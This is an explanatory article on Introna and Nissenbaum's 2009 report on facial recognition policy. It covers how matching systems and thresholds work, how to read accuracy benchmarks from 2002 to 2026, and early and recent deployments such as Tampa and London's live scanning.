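# Introna and Nissenbaum's 2009 Report on Facial Recognition Policy

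## What the report is and what it set out to do

*Facial Recognition Technology: A Survey of Policy and Implementation Issues* is a 2009 report by Lucas Introna of Lancaster University in England and Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of information technology then at New York University. New York University's Center for Catastrophe Preparedness and Response published it, and Lancaster's Department of Organisation, Work and Technology reissued it in 2010 as a working paper. It covers facial recognition technology (FRT), software that compares images of faces to check or find out who someone is. Introna and Nissenbaum surveyed what the technology could and could not do, and treated how well it works as part of the ethics of using it.

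This account of the report is based on its published abstract and on later works that quote or summarise it. Where a point comes from another work by Introna or Nissenbaum, that work is named.

Shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the New York congressman José Serrano conceived the centre that published the report, and Congress allocated $7 million for it, the US broadcaster VOA reported in 2002. The first plans were for case studies, training materials for emergency crews, and early-warning systems for biological, chemical and radiological attacks. VOA later put the federal funding at $14 million, provided through the new Department of Homeland Security. Its remit also included policy. In a retrospective published in India Education Diary as *Knowledge from Tragedy*, New York University says the centre coordinated research and produced recommendations on homeland security, and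 lists reports on facial recognition among the results.

Facial recognition counted as homeland security because of the hopes people placed in it after the 9/11 attacks. According to *Biometrics and Post-9/11 Technostalgia*, perhaps the most ambitious claim about identification technology at the time was that computerised face recognition might have helped avert the attacks. Bowyer's *Face Recognition Technology* (2004) retells a scenario from *Business Week* about Khalid al-Midhar, one of the hijackers, whom a Malaysian surveillance team had filmed earlier at a meeting in Kuala Lumpur. In the scenario, software turns the film into a digital map of his face, airport cameras identify him and set off an alarm, and the police arrest him. Joseph Atick of Identix, which sold a system called FaceIt, spoke of turning the country's cameras into "a national shield". In a poll just after the attacks,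 86% of respondents favoured using the technology to scan for suspected terrorists in various locations and at public events, and six months later 81% still did.

### One face through a system

An alarm would have sounded for al-Midhar only if each step in a series had worked.

A still or video camera, often one already in place for ordinary surveillance, captures the scene. The software finds the face in the frame (detection) and crops it out. It then adjusts the face's scale, position and lighting, and sometimes converts the picture to greyscale (normalisation). According to Welinder's *A Face Tells More than a Thousand Posts* (2012), this makes it easier to compare the face with others photographed under different conditions. The new image used in the comparison is called the probe.

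The software then reduces the probe to a template, a set of numbers that represents the face. In *Picturing Algorithmic Surveillance* (2004), Introna and Wood describe two types of method then in use. One measured how far a face differed from a standard face built from many images. The other located points such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and measured the distances and angles between them. Both discard information, and FaceIt kept as little as 84 bytes per face. Introna and Wood expected bias to enter at this step, because the method determines which differences between faces are kept.

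Current systems make the template differently. According to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, they use a neural network trained on photographs of tens of thousands to tens of millions of people. Through many layers of calculation, the network reduces a small picture, often 112 by 112 pixels and too coarse to show single hairs or pores, to a list of numbers. Suppliers largely switched to this method in the decade after 2014, so the 2009 report describes an earlier generation of software, though the order of the steps has stayed the same.

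The system compares a face against a gallery of stored images of known people, each with its own template. A piece of code called a comparator takes two templates and returns a single similarity score, often between 0 and 1. It cannot require an exact match, as a password check does, because no two photographs of a face are identical.

Somebody therefore has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. Suppose the passenger's probe scores 0.74 against one gallery image, 0.58 against a second and 0.31 against a third. With the threshold at 0.7, the system reports one match; at 0.5 it reports two, and at 0.8 none. If the first image shows the passenger, the 0.8 threshold produces a missed match, a failure to report a match between two images of the same person. If it shows someone who looks like the passenger, the 0.7 threshold produces a false match, a reported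 match between images of two different people. Bowyer stresses that moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other; reducing both requires better technology.

In the last step, an operator compares the probe with the gallery image and may dismiss the match because the age, height, weight or sex is plainly wrong. If the match looks plausible, the operator decides how to confirm the passenger's identity. Bowyer describes the whole arrangement modestly, as a way of directing scarce staff towards the people who most resemble someone on the list.

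Introna and Nissenbaum wrote in the 2009 report that facial recognition technology disrupts the normal flow of information "by connecting facial images with identity" and then with whatever else the system's database holds. Norval and Prasopoulou (2017) quote this passage in *Public faces?*. It draws on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting it came from.

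### Three tasks for the same software

Verification is a one-to-one comparison that tests whether a person is who they claim to be. For example, a phone that unlocks by face compares the face in front of it with the owner's. The National Academies include this among the common uses of facial recognition.

Identification is a one-to-many search for an unknown person in a set of known faces. For example, Facebook's photo-tagging feature, introduced in 2010, compared the faces in a new picture with faces that users had already labelled, and suggested names.

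In a watch-list search, the system checks whether a passer-by is on a limited list of wanted people, who need not be criminals. Most passers-by are not on the list. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Automated Facial Recognition* (2013) describes Ontario casinos that used cameras to compare everyone entering with a gallery of gamblers who had asked to be turned away. The system discarded images that matched nobody in the gallery.

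Some software processes faces without doing any of these things. Some advertising screens, for instance, detect a viewer's face and estimate the person's age and sex, but don't match the face to an individual.

The three tasks differ considerably in difficulty. Bowyer considers verification easier in one sense, because the software tests only one claimed identity, whereas each additional image in a gallery creates another chance of a false match. Someone unlocking a phone also faces the camera and wants to be recognised, while a passer-by may be looking elsewhere and may not know about the comparison. In a watch-list search, the right answer is nearly always "no match", so almost everyone exposed to a false match has no connection with the list. In 2012, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada advised the country's passport agency to prefer one-to-one matching because it lowers the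 risk of false matches and data breaches.

### Joining the technical and the political

Introna and Nissenbaum say in their abstract that the report aims to bridge "the divide between a purely technical and a purely socio-political analysis" of facial recognition technology. They thought this had become urgent as the technology moved out of the laboratory and into public life.

Technical and political analyses each go wrong on their own. On the technical side, the US government sponsored large comparative tests of commercial systems in 2000 and 2002. Introna and Wood relied on those tests, having little else to go on, but objected that the testers mostly measured efficiency and effectiveness, did not set out to look for bias, and examined the software outside the places where people would use it. On the political side, Bowyer collects mistakes from both sides of the argument over police scanning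 of the crowd at the 2001 Super Bowl. Congressman Ed Markey found it chilling that 100,000 people had "had their identities checked by the government". Bowyer calls this a subtle misunderstanding, and the steps above suggest why. A system recognises only people in its gallery, so it could not have told the police who the other spectators were. *Time* magazine called the system disguise-proof, which Bowyer calls wildly optimistic.

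Introna and Nissenbaum sorted the field into three groups. Facial recognition technology seemed ready to deploy for some tasks. In other areas, future technology or sound operating procedures might overcome the obstacles to performance. A last group of issues appeared intractable. On this view, whether facial recognition works depends on the particular task and its problems, so a good result at a passport counter does not show whether the technology would work with a street camera.

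The middle group covers two remedies, better procedures and better algorithms, which a buyer should keep separate. An agency can change its procedures at once, for instance by fixing the lighting at a counter or retaking a blurred photograph, but it has to wait for new algorithms to be developed. Introna and Nissenbaum name no specific use for any of the three groups in the abstract, and they word the sorting cautiously ("seems ready", "appear intractable"). They were judging the technology of 2009, and the boundaries between the groups were bound to move.

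Introna and Nissenbaum end the abstract by extending their concern with efficacy to ethical considerations. One reason to connect the two is that an intrusion on privacy needs a justification, usually some benefit such as security, and a system that does not work provides no such benefit. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada includes effectiveness in its test for federal institutions, which should ask whether a measure is demonstrably necessary, whether it is likely to be effective, whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the gain, and whether a less invasive method would do. An ineffective measure can hardly be proportionate, since there is no gain to justify the loss of privacy.

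A false alarm can also get someone interrogated and delayed overnight, as in a case that Introna and Wood retell from *Discover* magazine. Shortly after a facial recognition system was installed at the airport in Fresno, California, it raised an alarm on a man who, according to a vice-president of the company Pelco, looked as if he might be from the Middle East. The FBI detained him, and he caught his flight the next day. Introna and Wood suspect that the agents held him in case the software had detected something they had missed. They concede that the evidence is anecdotal and that other explanations are possible.

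Accuracy alone does not settle whether a facial recognition system is useful or whether its use is acceptable. Bowyer distinguishes a technical sense of "works", which concerns correct and false matches, from a behavioural one, which concerns what people do once they know the system is there. A system with only a 50% chance of recognising a listed terrorist might still keep that terrorist away from the airport. In their *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the National Academies treat poor performance as only one of two sources of concern about facial recognition, each needing its own analysis and policy response. Good performance removes one objection but may strengthen others, since a system that recognises everyone reliably is also better at tracking them.

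### The 2004 paper with David Wood

The closest earlier statement of Introna's concerns is the paper with Wood, then at the University of Newcastle. Introna and Wood mainly argue that facial recognition is a "silent" technology. An operator can add it to existing cameras without anyone noticing, the people scanned don't have to do anything, and the same software can be used in a supermarket, a casino or an airport. It is also obscure. Most of the code is proprietary, and even someone who could read all of it could not be sure that the machine was running that code. Only a few experts understand the statistical methods. Introna and Wood contrast this with road building. Communities expect consultation and impact studies before a new motorway is built, because informed people understand how it could harm them, but they don't expect the same before cameras with facial recognition are installed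 in a shopping mall.

Introna and Wood then argue that small technical differences can grow in use. Suppose the software recognises members of some groups slightly more easily than members of others. They reason that operators tired of false alarms will either start ignoring every alarm, which makes the system useless, or raise the threshold. They argue that with a higher threshold, the easily recognised groups will set off a larger share of the remaining alarms, and staff will take those alarms more seriously because the system now seems stricter. The second half of this argument is conjecture. Software that easily recognises a face in its gallery does not necessarily confuse that face with a stranger's, so the two tendencies need to be measured separately.

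Introna and Wood knew they had few observations. Few systems were running, and the installations were so sensitive that they didn't expect access soon, so they offered what they called a highly probable scenario instead of a field study. They called for closer study of the algorithms and their biases, studies of actual installations, and laws to prevent misuse and stop face templates from circulating without due process.

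## How to read a claim about accuracy

*Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (Phillips, Grother and colleagues, 2003) reports the US government's test of commercial systems, on which Introna and Wood relied. It gives success rates of 90%, 85%, 77%, 73%, 56% and about 50% for the leading software. These figures do not conflict, because the testers varied the task, the quality and age of the photographs, the size of the gallery and the threshold, all of which affected the result. An accuracy figure therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know the test conditions.

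### The 2002 test

Ten companies entered, and eight of them took the main test, which used 121,589 photographs of 37,437 Mexican applicants for US visas. The photographs were of good quality, with plain backgrounds, and none of the companies had seen them before.

In verification, the two leading systems accepted 90% of honest identity claims at a threshold that also let through 1% of impostors. They accepted 82% at a stricter threshold that let through 0.1% of impostors, and 96% at a looser one that let through 10%. A salesman could truthfully quote any of these numbers for the same software. The gap between companies was even larger, with the weakest system accepting only 34% of honest claims at the 1% threshold.

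The testers used a smaller collection of images to study lighting and pose. Ordinary changes in indoor lighting had little effect on the leading systems, but daylight had a large one. When the testers compared an indoor photograph with one taken outdoors on the same day, the best verification rate fell from 95% to 54%, again with 1% of impostors accepted. (The summary rounds the outdoor result to 50%.) Introna and Wood explain that the algorithms could not distinguish dark shadows from facial features. Turning the head reduced accuracy even more. One leading system identified only 26% of people looking left or right, in a gallery of just 87.

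Performance also fell by about 5 percentage points for each year between the two photographs. This matters to the police, who may have only an old picture of a suspect. Introna and Wood cite another study in which recognition dropped by 20% for images taken only two weeks apart, but they warn that the results are not directly comparable.

The testers also measured how gallery size affects identification. The best system ranked the right person first in 85% of searches with 800 people in the gallery, 83% with 1,600 and 73% with 37,437. Everyone in this part of the test was in the gallery, so the software never had to decide whether a person was missing from it, and these figures have no false-match rate. The watch-list test did require that decision. With false alarms on 1% of unlisted people, the best system detected and correctly identified 77% of listed people when the list had 25 names,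 69% when it had 300 and 56% when it had 3,000. The watch-list task is harder, so the result for 3,000 people is well below the 73% for a gallery twelve times as large.

Later writers have confused these tasks. Introna and Wood give the 73% as a result "at a false accept rate of 1%", which would make the software look better at rejecting strangers than the test showed. *Face-Recognition Surveillance*, a law review article by Fretty (2011), says that the best system identified faces with 90% accuracy indoors and 50% outdoors. Those are verification rates, so they do not mean that a street camera could match half the passers-by to their photos in a police gallery.

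### Stored images, staged trials and live use

Phillips and colleagues call their work a technology evaluation, meaning a test of software on stored images. Every system receives the same photographs, so the comparison is fair and other testers can repeat it. But such a test doesn't measure how people behave in front of a camera or how staff cope with the alerts.

A staged trial, or scenario evaluation, tests the system in a mock-up of its intended use, often with volunteers whose identities the testers know. Results can be much worse than on stored images. In a trial at Palm Beach airport that Introna and Wood cite, the system correctly identified 15 volunteers only 47% of the time, with a database of 250 images. An operational evaluation measures the system in live use, with the real crowd and lighting. The operator can count false alerts but usually can't count missed matches, because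 nobody knows how many listed people walked past unnoticed.

Phillips and colleagues recommend using their test to judge whether facial recognition could meet a need at all and to choose systems for a staged trial, but not as a buyer's guide. The buyer should first settle the task, the size of the gallery, the age of its photographs, whether the cameras will be open or hidden, and how many doubtful cases the staff can handle in a given time. Even a small change in these requirements can alter performance significantly.

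### From 37,437 people to 5.5 million

Introna and Wood used the 2002 results to estimate how accurate the software would be with a national database. They imagined a gallery of mugshots as large as the British fingerprint database, which held about 5.5 million records. Phillips and colleagues had found that accuracy fell by two to three percentage points each time the gallery doubled in size, and Introna and Wood used a figure of 2.5.

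A population of 5.5 million is roughly 147 times larger than one of 37,437, which is about 7.2 doublings. At a loss of 2.5 points per doubling, accuracy falls by 18 points, from 73% to 55%. Introna and Nissenbaum give 32% for poor conditions, apparently by subtracting the same 18 points from the outdoor figure of 50%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate is uncertain. The published results cover about five and a half doublings, from 800 people to 37,437, and the estimate extends the trend by seven more. A loss of two percentage points per doubling would give 59%, and a loss of three would give 51%. The 32% is even more uncertain because it subtracts a loss measured in identification from a verification rate. Introna and Wood caution that the effects of age, lighting and gallery size cannot necessarily be added together.

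The larger problem is that the slope described only the software of 2002. It would predict that about 52% of searches of a gallery of 12 million return the right entry. According to the National Academies, the leading algorithms of 2023 did so in 99.9% of searches of a gallery that size. Those searches used standardised mugshots, but the 2002 visa photographs were good too, so better software probably explains most of the difference.

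The National Academies also explain why searches can remain accurate as the gallery grows. To avoid a false match, the threshold must be above the highest score that any stranger in the gallery gets against the probe. That score rises slowly as strangers are added, just as the tallest person among 10,000 is only slightly taller than the tallest among 1,000. The operator can therefore raise the threshold slightly and lose few true matches. Identical twins are the exception, because current algorithms cannot tell them apart. They make up about 0.4% of US births, so a large gallery will contain many people whose twin can trigger a false match.

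### What an error rate means in a crowd

In an invented case, a camera scans 10,000 passers-by, 5 of whom are on a watch list. The system catches 80% of listed people, so it raises 4 correct alerts. The number of false alerts depends on what share of the other 9,995 people it wrongly matches to someone on the list.

| False-match rate per passer-by | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
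|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | about 100 | about 4% |
| 0.1% | 4 | about 10 | about 29% |

At the 1% rate, the system gives the right answer for about 99% of the people it scans, but 96 of every 100 alerts are false. A vendor could advertise the 99%, although a system that never raised an alert would score higher, at 99.95%. Most alerts are false because so few of the people scanned are on the list. If 500 of the 10,000 were on it, the same system would raise 400 correct alerts and about 95 false ones.

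The table makes the stricter setting look better than it is, because it keeps the catch rate at 80% while the false-match rate falls tenfold. Raising the threshold alone would also lower the catch rate, just as the best verification rate in 2002 fell from 90% to 82% at a stricter threshold.

A buyer must also ask whether a false-match rate applies to each person scanned or to each comparison between two images. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, works through the difference with a casino. Grother works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government agency that tests these algorithms, and was one of the authors of the 2002 test. If a single comparison produces a false match with probability *f*, and the gallery holds *N* people, the chance that a visitor who is not listed matches somebody is

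1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

If a gallery holds *N* people and each comparison independently has a probability *f* of a false match, the chance of at least one false match per search is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, which is roughly *N* × *f* when that product is small. Suppose a casino keeps a list of 500 cheats and sets *f* at one in a million. Each visitor then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, and 10,000 visitors a day produce about 5 false alerts. A seemingly low rate of 1% per comparison would set off a false alert for more than 99% of visitors. Grother notes that some algorithms instead keep the rate per search roughly constant as the gallery grows. The rate also varies between groups of people, so no single value of *f* holds for a whole crowd.

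Thresholds can mislead because some companies express them as percentages. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) recounts a dispute over Amazon's Rekognition software. The American Civil Liberties Union reported that the software had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots of other people. Amazon replied that the testers had used the default threshold of 80%, whereas its documentation recommended 99% for police work. The testers answered that a default setting that produces such errors is dangerous. Neither 80% nor 99% is the probability that a match is correct. The National Academies explain that every developer uses its own scale for similarity scores, and some scales run as high as 19,000.

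### Results from 2025 and 2026

NIST still tests algorithms that companies submit, using images it keeps private so that nobody can tune software to them. The table compares the 2002 verification result with recent results from the Federation of American Scientists. Each row gives the best system's result. The result for 12 million mugshots comes from the trade news site Biometric Update, in *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*.

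| Date | Task and images | False-match rate | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Verification, visa photographs | 1% of comparisons | 10% |
| 2025 | Verification, high-quality frontal photographs | 0.003% of comparisons | 0.13% |
| 2025 | Search of 1.6 million mugshots | 0.3% of searches | 0.05% |
| 2025 | Search of 12 million mugshots | 0.3% of searches | 0.07% |
| March 2026 | Verification, mugshots | 0.0001% of comparisons | 0.2% |

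The verification results for 2025 and 2026 are hard to compare. The 2026 result looks worse, but its threshold was about 30 times stricter and the photographs were different. The two searches are easier to compare. The gallery of 12 million is more than seven times the size of the other, but its miss rate is only slightly higher. In 2002, accuracy declined steeply as galleries grew.

Companies often advertise their rank instead of an error rate. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm had achieved top performance in NIST's latest one-to-many test. A rank shows only how an algorithm compares with its competitors, and it can vary by category. In early 2025 NEC's software came first in three categories and second in the other five. A buyer also needs to know which product is on offer, since the best result reveals little about the rest of the market. NIST's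 verification test includes more than 350 algorithms. One that ranked 112th in its best category missed 1.08% of true matches at a false-match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

### Whether benchmarks overstate performance

Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), in *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, argue that figures such as 99.95% do not show how accurate the technology is in practice. They say the test images are too clean. Webcam pictures make up only 14% of NIST's dataset, and even these lack the sunglasses, bad weather, motion blur and crowding of a real street. They also say that the galleries are too small, since some systems search hundreds of millions of faces, and that the people in the galleries are not representative of those the police scan.

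Good evidence supports the objection about images. The Federation of American Scientists reports that when the best system for searching mugshots matched kiosk photographs against visa pictures instead, its misses rose from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 30. A kiosk is a fairly easy setting. The National Academies describe a harder test, which used two surveillance images of one of the Boston Marathon bombers and a gallery of 12 million. Ten recent algorithms ranked him first from one image, despite blur and a partly hidden chin, but none succeeded with the other, which was blurred, shadowed and taken from above. Poor images can also cause false matches. Grother shows that a picture of only 32 by 24 pixels can score highly against a photograph of somebody else.

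The objection about gallery size is harder to settle. The National Academies consider searches of several hundred million faces viable, apart from the problem of twins, while Canmetin and colleagues say their own research shows that accuracy could fall much further. Both views concern galleries much larger than those in NIST's mugshot test, which goes up to 12 million people.

Canmetin and colleagues also cite a review of trials by London's Metropolitan Police, which could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct. This is worrying for anyone the police stop, but it does not show that the software performed worse than in the laboratory. The figure, about 19%, is a share of alerts, and the invented crowd above shows that a system with a low false-match rate can still be wrong in most of its alerts. To compare the trials with a benchmark, we would need to know how many people the cameras scanned.

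The reply to the critics is that the measured gains are too large to be plausibly explained by different photographs. In 2002 the best systems missed 10% of true matches while accepting 1% of impostors. By March 2026 the best system missed 0.2% while accepting one in a million, so it made a fiftieth of the misses at a false-match rate 10,000 times lower. Accuracy has also improved on harder images. The miss rate of 1 in 30 on kiosk photographs is about a third of the best systems' rate on posed visa pictures in 2002, even though the 2002 task was easier. Grother gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One algorithm from 2014 gave the pair a score that 48% of comparisons between different people would have reached. With an algorithm from 2024, fewer than one in two million would have reached the pair's score.

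Both sides can be right, because benchmarks are good evidence that the software has improved but poor evidence of how often it will be wrong with a particular camera on a particular street. Grother comes close to this position when he says that a face search will succeed every time if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the gallery, the stored photograph is not too old, and the image is unaltered and reasonably clear. The photograph's age remains a limit for young people. In searches of 1.6 million travellers, one 2024 algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored photographs had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens.

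The National Academies point out that an operator benefits from recent gains in accuracy only if it buys the new algorithms and runs them on its own images. If an agency still uses software it bought in 2014, a 2026 benchmark of newer algorithms doesn't show how accurate its system is.

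## How to judge where and how a system is used

A working facial recognition system depends on accurate software and on the operator's choices about where to put the camera, whom to look for and what to do when the system reports a match. Tests and trials suggest that recognition is generally harder in settings where the operator has less control over the pose, the light and the stored photographs.

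### Four settings, from easiest to hardest

Unlocking a phone is one of the easiest uses of facial recognition. As the National Academies explain, the same camera takes both the stored image and the new one, the developer controls every component, and nearly everyone who tries to unlock the phone is its owner. The usual failure is a missed match, after which the owner has to try again or enter a PIN.

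A border desk is nearly as favourable, because the operator controls the camera and the traveller stands still. US Customs and Border Protection says it has compared the faces of more than 300 million travellers and stopped more than 1,800 impostors, or about one in 167,000. The count does not include impostors who got through. But if impostors are even roughly that rare, most of the people the system rejects will be honest travellers, so the desk needs an officer who can check their documents.

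Searching a file of good photographs is harder, because the system compares each face with many others. Mexico used the FaceIt software to look for duplicate voter registrations in its July 2000 election (Brey 2004, *Ethical Aspects of Facial Recognition Systems in Public Places*). Lynch (2012) told a Senate committee in *What Facial Recognition Technology Means for Privacy and Civil Liberties* that by 2012 at least 31 US states were running facial recognition on driver's licence photographs, generally to stop fraud. The licensing agency can require a plain background and a frontal pose, and its staff can study a possible match without keeping anyone waiting. Errors usually occur because the stored photograph is old or two people look alike.

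A search that starts from a surveillance image is harder still. Suppose the police have a picture of someone running from a robbery and compare it with a gallery of mugshots. They control the gallery, but they can't ask the robber to face the camera. The robber may not be in the gallery, and a system set to return a ranked list of candidates will then list only other people. The Federation of American Scientists describes a case in which police relied on a grainy photo of a hooded, partly hidden face, which nobody could expect to produce a reliable identification.

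The police can refuse to search with such a picture, or look for more footage. Fretty cites an experiment in which one algorithm's accuracy rose from 83% to 96%, and another's from 65% to 99%, when the video clip lasted eight seconds instead of one.

Scanning a crowd live combines the problems of poor images and watch lists. People look away, walk behind one another and pass through shadow, and staff have to act on an alert before the person leaves. The operator controls little except the position of the cameras, the list and the threshold. Fretty quotes the security specialist Stephen Graham as writing that the technology works only "when people stand in line in decent lighting conditions".

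Some operators get round this by scanning people one at a time. Many sports and concert venues scan people at close range as they come through the entry gates. A scan at a stadium gate may therefore be more like a passport check than a street camera scan, even though the gate and the street camera both use a watch list.

### The early trials

The first trials in public places went badly, although most produced too little data to show exactly how badly. Fretty reports that at the 2001 Super Bowl in Tampa, Florida, the system flagged 19 people as criminal suspects and the police arrested nobody.

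The Tampa police then added FaceIt to 36 existing cameras in Ybor City, an entertainment district, and switched it on in June 2001. In Brey's description, the gallery held 30,000 images of people wanted on warrants, people convicted of sexual offences, and missing children and runaways. The software rated each resemblance from 1 to 10 and sounded an alarm at 8.5. An officer at the command post then radioed colleagues on the street, who stopped the person and checked their identity. The system produced several false matches in the first few weeks. The police eventually abandoned it because of its false alarms, and as far as Introna and Wood could establish, it had never correctly identified anyone.

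The London borough of Newham had started earlier, in October 1998, and by 2001 had connected FaceIt to 300 cameras. The police there also admitted that the system had not identified anyone on their list. Introna and Wood allow that perhaps nobody on the list had walked past. However, a journalist from *The Guardian*, whose picture was in the database, deliberately went into both zones the cameras covered, and the system missed him. A former director of Britain's Police Information Technology Organisation nonetheless wrote in 2002 of a successful system in London's East End, but Introna and Wood reject that description.

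Airports offered better conditions, but the system tested at Palm Beach still had a success rate of only 47%. The best software in the government's 2002 test reached 69% on stored images, with a list of similar size. The gap is a rough indication of how much accuracy a system could lose in a real building, since Palm Beach's 15 volunteers are too few for a precise rate and the two tests may have used different thresholds.

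Fretty reports that a 2003 trial at Boston's Logan airport had an estimated failure rate of 38.6%, and that airports that followed Logan had similar trouble. The figure is hard to use because it does not separate missed matches from false ones.

This evidence gave people in 2009 good reason to doubt that the technology could pick a face out of a crowd, but it concerned software that suppliers have since replaced.

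### Live scanning in London

London is now a good place to test that doubt. Its Metropolitan Police are Europe's heaviest users of live facial recognition, according to Fussey's *Facial recognition* (2025). The force's *Live Facial Recognition* describes the technology as a real-time aid for finding people on a watch list.

Fussey writes that the police used a list of about 9,000 people at the coronation of King Charles III in 2023 and made one arrest. A six-month pilot in Croydon produced far more arrests, according to the force's figures in SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The police fixed cameras to street furniture such as lampposts, watched the results remotely and kept officers nearby to stop anyone the system matched. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports much weaker results on the railways.

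| Operation | People scanned | Arrests | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronation, 2023 (Fussey) | not given | 1 | not given |
| Croydon pilot, reported June 2026 (SC Media) | over 470,000 | 173 | not given |
| Rail trial, reported September 2026 (Liang) | over 500,000 | none directly | 1 |

The rail system produced only one false match. Its false alarm rate was more than 600 times lower than that of the Fresno airport system Introna and Wood describe, which raised about one false alarm for every 750 passengers. The two systems surely used different galleries and thresholds, so better software may not explain the whole improvement, but false alarms on the scale that ended the Tampa project are no longer inevitable.

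The rail trial also cost £320,000 and did not lead directly to any arrests. As in Newham, this could mean either that hardly anyone on the list passed the cameras or that the system missed them. A high threshold could cause such misses while also keeping false matches down. The police could find out by putting volunteers on the list and sending them past the cameras, as the *Guardian* journalist did.

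In Croydon the police made about one arrest for every 2,700 people who passed the cameras. Without the number of alerts, nobody can work out how often the system was wrong. Fussey reports that in 2020 the Metropolitan Police claimed a false-positive rate of between 0.00% and 0.13%. At 0.13%, 470,000 people would set off about 600 false alerts, compared with about one at the rate in the rail trial.

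Brey argues that errors alone would be a strong objection only if catching one felon meant stopping and questioning dozens of innocent people. Even 600 false alerts would come to three or four for each arrest in Croydon, so errors alone are probably not a strong objection to the pilot. Brey treats privacy as a separate and deeper problem.

Fussey objects that the police divide their errors by the number of people scanned, which makes almost any system look good and hides how many people officers may have wrongly stopped. That rate is still useful for predicting how many false alerts a larger deployment would cause, but the police should publish it with the share of alerts that were wrong and the number of people officers stopped.

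Arrest totals leave out missed matches, and they don't show how many arrests led to convictions or how many of the people arrested the police would have found anyway. The Croydon total may also count the same commuter many times.

Police justify the technology partly by its results, such as the arrest in Croydon of a registered sex offender who then received a two-year prison sentence. They also point to the labour it saves, since watching a screen for hours to spot a wanted person who may appear for a second or two is tedious and expensive. Mark Rowley, the commissioner of the Metropolitan Police, plans to use more technology while his budget is tight. In Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026), he argues that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals". The force intends to put fixed cameras in the West End and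 Soho by the end of 2026.

SC Media reports that the campaign group Big Brother Watch wants the force to stop using live facial recognition until Parliament has legislated, citing racial bias and the case of a man whom police wrongly arrested after a match. Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, describes polling in which a majority of Londoners raised concerns, including about errors and surveillance. Fussey's objection would remain even if the system made no errors, because the police normally need some suspicion before they put a person under surveillance, but live facial recognition scans everyone first and rules people out afterwards.

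The London figures weaken earlier doubts about whether the software could cope with a crowd, but they support doubts about whether scanning a particular place finds enough wanted people to justify the cost and the intrusion. Croydon and the railways had similar numbers of passers-by but very different numbers of arrests, so a good result in one place does not reliably predict the result in another.

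### What the operator has to decide

Introna and Nissenbaum's abstract does not specify which operating procedures would help, but other writers and the trials themselves give a fairly clear idea of what an operator has to decide and be ready to defend.

**Purpose.** The operator should be able to say what the problem is and why facial recognition is a sensible way to address it. Tampa did this badly. The police became interested after the software's developer approached them, and the city council approved the plan in May 2001 without a public hearing. Some members later said they had not realised what they were voting for. A second vote split 3–3, so the mayor decided.

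A system with a narrow purpose also has to keep to it. Brey calls the spread of a technology beyond its original use "function creep" and describes four ways it can happen: the operator adds new kinds of people to the database, finds new uses for the system, gives new users access, or moves it to a new type of place. In an example from the National Academies, federal grants helped pay for cameras with facial recognition in US public housing. The cameras were meant to prevent crime, but the footage was used to help evict tenants, sometimes for minor rule violations.

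Public support also depends on purpose. In three studies of American attitudes, Kugler found that people were generally comfortable with the government using facial recognition to investigate serious crimes or secure places such as airports, but often not with its casual use in public spaces.

Each category of people in a watch-list gallery needs a reason for inclusion, and staff need to know what a match allows them to do. Tampa's list included both people wanted on warrants and people with past convictions. A warrant allowed officers to make an arrest, but a past conviction alone did not. Private operators can be even less selective. Madison Square Garden in New York reportedly used facial recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing it.

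Agencies sometimes search an existing gallery of photographs that was collected for another purpose. Lynch reports that the FBI worked with North Carolina to look for criminals in the state's licence records. British Columbia tried to identify people in the 2011 Stanley Cup riots from its own licence photographs, and the province's privacy commissioner found that this broke Canadian privacy law.

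Removing people from a gallery takes as much planning as adding them. In 2012 the High Court of England and Wales ruled that the police could not lawfully keep photographs of people arrested but never convicted. According to Fussey, such images were still in British police databases more than a decade later. Shops that pool lists of suspected shoplifters face a similar difficulty, because a correction in one shop has to reach all the others.

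**Open or covert use.** Tampa put up signs reading "Smart CCTV is in use", and the developer's guidelines called for them. Signs allow people to object or take another route, and they may deter offenders, though they also warn anyone trying to avoid the police. Fussey argues that even a clearly signposted system is partly covert, because passers-by can't know whether they are on the watchlist. An operator can reduce this problem by publishing the categories of people it looks for, without naming anyone.

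The threshold and staffing should be judged together because the threshold determines how many alerts the staff must handle. At Fresno's rate of one false alarm per 750 passengers, an airport with 30,000 passengers a day would have 40 false alarms daily. If the staff can check only ten, the operator needs a higher threshold, a shorter watchlist or more people. Staff training also matters. The Federation of American Scientists partly blames untrained users and poor photographs for the harm facial recognition did at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

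**After an alert.** Having a human check every match, as operators often promise, is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Introna and Wood cite research showing that people are not very good at matching faces under pressure. Fussey adds that a match can prime officers to assume guilt. In Tampa, police tried to arrest the wrong man because of a human error that involved no software. A newspaper had printed pictures of people the cameras had scanned, and a reader mistook one man for her ex-husband, who was wanted for child neglect.

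A better check uses evidence other than the face. Some hospitals let nurses open a drugs cabinet by facial recognition, and a nurse whom the system fails to recognise can use an electronic card instead. On the street, officers can ask for identification before they do anything else. Officers in Tampa did this, and when people were not wanted, they explained the mistake and let them go. Fussey writes that in Britain a match counts as reasonable suspicion for a stop and search, so a false match can lead to a search as well as questions.

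## Privacy, fairness and accountability, and the report's later use

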